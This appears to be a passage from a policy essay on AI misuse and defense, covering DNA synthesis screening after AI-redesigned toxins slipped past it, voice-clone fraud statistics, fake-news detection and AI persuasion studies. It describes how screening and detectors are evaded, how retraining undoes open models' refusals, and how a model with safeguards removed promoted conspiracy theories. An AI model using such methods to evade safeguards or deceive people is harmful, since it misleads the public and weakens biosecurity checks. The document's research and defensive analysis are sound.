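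It is also unclear how long lack of skill will hold people back. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site trial partly supports this. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the organizers had expected to be hard without a teacher, but about 95 percent of all participants did not complete the core sequence.

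Automation could let people skip hands-on practice. Scientists in Shanghai built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run the equipment. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that humans still set up the laboratory, prepared the materials and dealt with some breakdowns. The demonstrations didn't involve living cells or test whether a novice could do anything dangerous.

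### A weakness with someone to notify

In at least one case in biology, disclosure led to a repair, much as it does in software. Many companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a requested sequence resembles a known danger. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft used AI design tools to change a known toxin's sequence while preserving its structure and possibly its effect. They sent the new sequences to four DNA companies, and virtually all of them passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The researchers worked only in simulation, so they didn't establish how many of the proteins would have been toxic.

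At a workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised the team not to circulate the paper. The team alerted biosecurity experts in federal agencies and an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, as AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) recounts. The team then worked discreetly on a fix for ten months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. The study appeared in *Science* in October 2025, after screening providers had the patches. The team put the sensitive data under controlled access.

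*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the patches to screening software greatly improved detection of the redesigned proteins that were more likely to keep working. Detection is still incomplete, and the team had to predict which variants would work, so a dangerous variant predicted to be unlikely to work might get through.

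In 2019 the EFF objected that there was no vendor to notify about believable fake news. In this case there were several vendors, and they could update their software without waiting for a vaccine or a cure. The fix was possible because a digital design is harmless until somebody makes it, and most people who want DNA buy it. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier account of the project, calls this step a key choke point. Keeping the finding quiet for ten months did defenders little harm, since the people who could fix the problem already knew about it. The vendors will need to repeat the fix as design tools improve.

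### The suppliers nobody checks

A patch to DNA screening software has no effect at a supplier that doesn't screen its orders. People who ignore an ordinary software patch mostly endanger their own systems, but a single careless DNA supplier can endanger people who have no connection to it.

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), verify their customers and report suspicious orders. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA in a laboratory, which must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized. It takes full effect in October 2027. But it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, and suppliers that serve only them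 have little reason to pay for screening, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). Two bills in Congress would extend the rules.

American law also can't bind suppliers abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, says foreign companies may adopt screening anyway to keep access to American customers, and describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

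Joshua Monrad and colleagues (2026) of Sentinel Bio, which helped to fund the Active Site trial, set a goal for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and they want disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers don't. The second condition matters a great deal because, if 80 percent screen, an attacker who picks a supplier at random has a one in five chance of finding one that doesn't, while an attacker with a list of the suppliers that don't screen is certain to find one. Researchers who test suppliers therefore have good reason to publish the overall failure rate and give the names of those that fail only to regulators.

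### Faster design, slower delivery

Defenders use the same tools. A more efficient way to copy DNA helps a vaccine laboratory as much as a hostile one, and far more laboratories work on medicine than on weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's contribution to solutions deserves at least as much attention as the threat. Bengio and colleagues think AI could speed up vaccine and antiviral drug development and help detect outbreaks early, and that this will likely be a key part of the response. But they found little concrete evidence on how well most such protective measures work against AI-related risks. So far, defenders' gains are harder to document than the modest gains for novices.

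Better design also speeds up only the first part of developing a vaccine. Moderna settled on the design of its covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but US regulators didn't authorize it until December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the time in between. AI can suggest better candidates, so fewer trials fail, but researchers still have to wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond and for side effects to appear. Factories then have to make the doses, and health workers have to deliver them.

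Early detection helps because it starts all of this sooner. Some other defenses, such as reducing the spread of infections indoors or using drugs that work against many viruses, don't depend on knowing the pathogen. These weaken the argument that defenders must prepare separately for every threat. According to the forum post *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts that biology has an asymmetry between attack and defense but thinks future technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense.

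### Pathogen data in open models

Developers of open biological models can try to limit misuse by excluding data about dangerous pathogens from training. The best argument for this is that anyone can download an open model and retrain it to undo its refusals. Bengio and colleagues cite research on open-weight models in which removing harmful material from the training data was ten times more effective against such retraining than defenses added afterward. Scientists with a legitimate need could still get the data through a vetting process. A researcher interviewed in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) proposes large public projects to produce data for curing diseases, with tiered access to the datasets most prone to misuse.

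Opponents can reply that the same data trains a model to predict how a pathogen will behave and to design treatments for it, so a model trained on little data about dangerous viruses is a poor tool for fighting them. Vetting also takes time, and it delays small laboratories and researchers in countries without an approved institution most, though they may be closest to the next outbreak. Much biological data is already public, so a skilled attacker could download it and train the model on what was left out.

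That last objection is strong for data that anyone can already download, because leaving it out of training mainly stops people who can't retrain a model. It is much weaker for new measurements that only one laboratory or company has. Attackers can't easily get those by other means, and a developer who restricts them can still share them with vaccine researchers. Tiered access is therefore most justified for unpublished data that could aid misuse.

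## Forgery, fraud and persuasion: who gains when AI imitates people

Software makers and DNA suppliers can fix a weakness once somebody reports it. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI differs from computer security mainly because so much of its misuse exploits weaknesses that no company can fix. AI automates things only people used to do, such as speaking in a recognizable voice, so attackers can use it to exploit the habits people rely on when they deal with each other, which are hard to give up because they are useful.

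In a 2019 fraud, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. According to the victim's insurer, the head of a British energy company sent about €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary, believing he was talking to his boss at the German parent company. People treat a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is speaking, and they are nearly always right. If they stopped trusting familiar voices, they would avoid some frauds but would also doubt real calls from colleagues and relatives. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly worry that warning the public about fake text might lead people to distrust true information as well.

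### How much fraud involves AI

Victims who filed complaints with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, including $893 million in complaints that mentioned AI (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026).

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
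| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All internet crime | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

Frauds like the one in 2019 accounted for little of the AI-related losses. They are classed as business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or a supplier to get a company to send money. Calls that imitate a relative in distress cost victims just over $5 million. Most of the losses came from investment scams, where criminals use AI to fake celebrity endorsements and to hold thousands of conversations, each worded differently. Gangs in Southeast Asia have staffed many such scams with trafficked workers, and software that can hold the conversations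 lets them approach far more people.

The true share could be higher or lower. Victims mention AI only if they notice it, and they don't notice a good imitation. The FBI infers from the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion that many victims of investment scams don't realize how far AI may be involved. But the gap would be the same if most of those scams had used no AI. The total also includes the whole loss from each complaint, even if AI played only a small part. The FBI's tables have no AI figures for 2023 or 2024, so they don't show a trend.

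### Can the generator catch its own fakes?

Researchers who favor publishing generators often argue that the same models can detect fakes. The best early evidence came from *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019). To study disinformation, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built Grover, a model that writes a news article to fit a given headline. Readers found propaganda more trustworthy after Grover had rewritten it, and its average rating rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. The team then trained Grover to tell its own articles from human ones. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the best other detectors and 50 percent for guessing.

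Part of Grover's lead came from size, since its best detector had 1.5 billion parameters and its rivals had at most 355 million. At 355 million parameters, Grover was about 80 percent accurate against the largest generator, and GPT-2 was about 70 percent accurate. A Grover detector larger than the generator was more than 98 percent accurate, so the side with the bigger model has an advantage.

Detectors also need examples to learn from. A detector trained on only a handful of articles from the attacker's model did no better than guessing, but adding articles from a smaller version of Grover raised its accuracy to around 78 percent. This is a good argument for publication, because defenders can train detectors on text from public models before they have caught many fakes from a private one. Zellers and colleagues concluded that keeping generators private would leave people with little recourse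 against attackers.

Shevlane and Dafoe raise two difficulties. The first is that a forger can also use the detector, generating many articles and publishing only those that pass. When Zellers and colleagues, who built Grover, tried this, the articles that passed were harder to detect until the detector had trained on many of them. A forger can then filter against the retrained version. The forger tests in private, while defenders have to find the new fakes before they can learn from them. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore see a reason not to make detectors freely available. However, Zellers and colleagues found that filtering didn't work well on very long texts.

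A detector can also work and still be too expensive or intrusive to use. To catch a caller impersonating a chief executive, a phone company might have to monitor everyone's calls and pay for the computing, and it might sometimes flag a genuine conversation.

Detectors also do worse on fakes that circulate online than on laboratory ones. Deepfake-Eval-2024 tested leading open-source detectors on fakes that circulated online that year. Compared with older test sets, a standard accuracy score fell by 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images. Commercial detectors did better but fell short of human forensic analysts. For text, OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 that caught 26 percent of AI-written passages in the company's own tests and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human-written ones. OpenAI withdrew it within six months because of its low accuracy. Both sets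 of results predate today's generators and detectors.

Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice, and a detector catches 95 percent of the clones but wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine calls. In a million calls, it would flag 95 of the 100 fakes and 9,999 genuine calls, so more than 99 percent of its alarms would be false.

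The same detector is far more useful where fakes are common. If one in ten phone requests for an urgent transfer to a new account were fake, then in 1,000 such requests the detector would flag 95 fakes and only 9 genuine ones. A bank could run it only on those requests and leave other calls private. This approach is harder to apply to text, because so many people now use AI to write ordinary emails that knowing a machine wrote a message reveals little about whether it is honest.

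### Persuasion in both directions

AI can also change people's minds by argument, without forging anything. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. A conversation shifted opinions 41 to 52 percent more than a 200-word message from the same model. Tailoring the arguments to the person, which many people had feared most, added less than one percentage point.

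Packing the conversation with facts and evidence helped more. Models told to do this were 27 percent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible, but they were often less accurate. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78 percent under others. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, which suggests that the errors are a by-product of making so many claims.

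In another 2025 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat an earlier version of GPT-4o. The team concludes that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on commercial ones. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, though, the weights alone were not sufficient, because the model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on 56,283 conversations with people. An attacker would have to build something similar unless somebody published the finished system.

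In later experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. AI shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. It also raised more than professional fundraisers. Participants who could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children gave 21 pence more after talking to AI, and 7 pence more after talking to a fundraiser, than people who had chatted about something else.

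AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while human debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, AI only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

Whether participants felt that a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Among people the team contacted again after five to ten months, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A campaign might have to keep people talking to get lasting results, and these participants had signed up for paid studies in which the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

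Defenders can use the same ability to correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello and colleagues asked believers to describe a conspiracy theory and their evidence for it, then had GPT-4 Turbo respond to that evidence. Their belief in the theory fell by roughly 20 percent and stayed down for two months, according to Such Science's *Short dialogues with AI chatbots can reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories*.

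A 2025 follow-up cited by the ADL, an organization that fights antisemitism, suggests that the facts do most of the persuading. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that the effect doesn't depend on whether people think they are talking to a machine or a person. The effect also extends to new rumors, which people have had little time to rebut. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, in which a conversation with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories more than a fact sheet did.

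AI can also argue for conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that this raised belief by 13.6 points on average, about as much as debunking lowered it. That experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, but the standard version had similar effects. Debunking had a modest advantage in producing large changes, with 16 percent of people moving by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent when the AI promoted the theory. Which side gains more in practice will depend largely on who can get people to talk to their AI. That may be easier for a propagandist than for a fact-checker, whose audience has to be willing to hear its beliefs challenged.

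### What happened in elections

In 2019 OpenAI and others feared a flood of machine-written fake news. Evidence from the 2024 elections suggests the fear was overstated, at least for that year. Meta reported that AI content on politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during major elections. In October 2024 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 20 deceptive operations since January but had seen no meaningful breakthrough in their ability to build viral audiences. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan judged that half of 78 uses of AI in that year's elections were not meant to deceive. The deceptive ones would have cost little to make without AI, so using AI added little marginal risk.

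Meta and OpenAI can count only what they or their fact-checkers notice, so these figures may miss covert campaigns. But the figures fit the simple explanation that propagandists already had plenty of false stories and lacked people who would read and believe them.

Coordinated AI agents might help with that shortage. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues argued in 2025 that groups of agents could pose as members of an online community for long periods, remember earlier conversations and make a fringe opinion look widely shared. Fact-checkers who rate single posts would have trouble noticing this. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way conversations with voters. The persuasion experiments make the idea more credible, because conversations persuade better than single messages and an agent costs much less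 than a canvasser. But unlike the 2024 record, the argument about agents is a forecast, and it depends on strangers choosing to keep talking.

### Repairs that need no detector

Some defenses work no matter how good the fake is. If a company requires staff to confirm every new payment request by calling back on a number already on file, a cloned voice is not enough to get the money. A criminal would also have to take over the phone number, which happens (the FBI received 971 complaints of SIM swapping in 2025) but takes more work. The rule only protects companies that adopt it and follow it even when the supposed boss is in a hurry. Business email compromise still cost $3 billion in 2025, which suggests that many companies don't have such a rule or don't follow it.

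Banks can apply a similar check for everyone. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to tell customers whether the name they typed matches the account they are about to pay, and British banks run a comparable service. This doesn't help much against investment scams, where victims often send cryptocurrency and believe in the scheme they are paying into. The FBI's Operation Level Up looks for people in the middle of such scams and warns them. The FBI estimates that the operation has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024, but victims lost $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025 alone.

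For photographs and video, a camera or editing program can attach a signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed. Google's Pixel 10 phones do this for every photo, using a standard called C2PA that many technology and media companies support. A newspaper can use the record to show that a picture is genuine. A missing record proves little, because most genuine files don't have one and many websites remove the record from uploaded pictures.

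Persuasion is harder to guard against, because people don't need anyone's approval to change their minds. Messaging platforms could limit how much and how fast new accounts write, without having to determine whether a machine is writing. In the 2026 experiments, such a limit removed AI's advantage over the best human persuaders. But an operator could still run thousands of accounts at once, so platforms would also have to make accounts harder to create, which would burden people with good reasons to stay anonymous.
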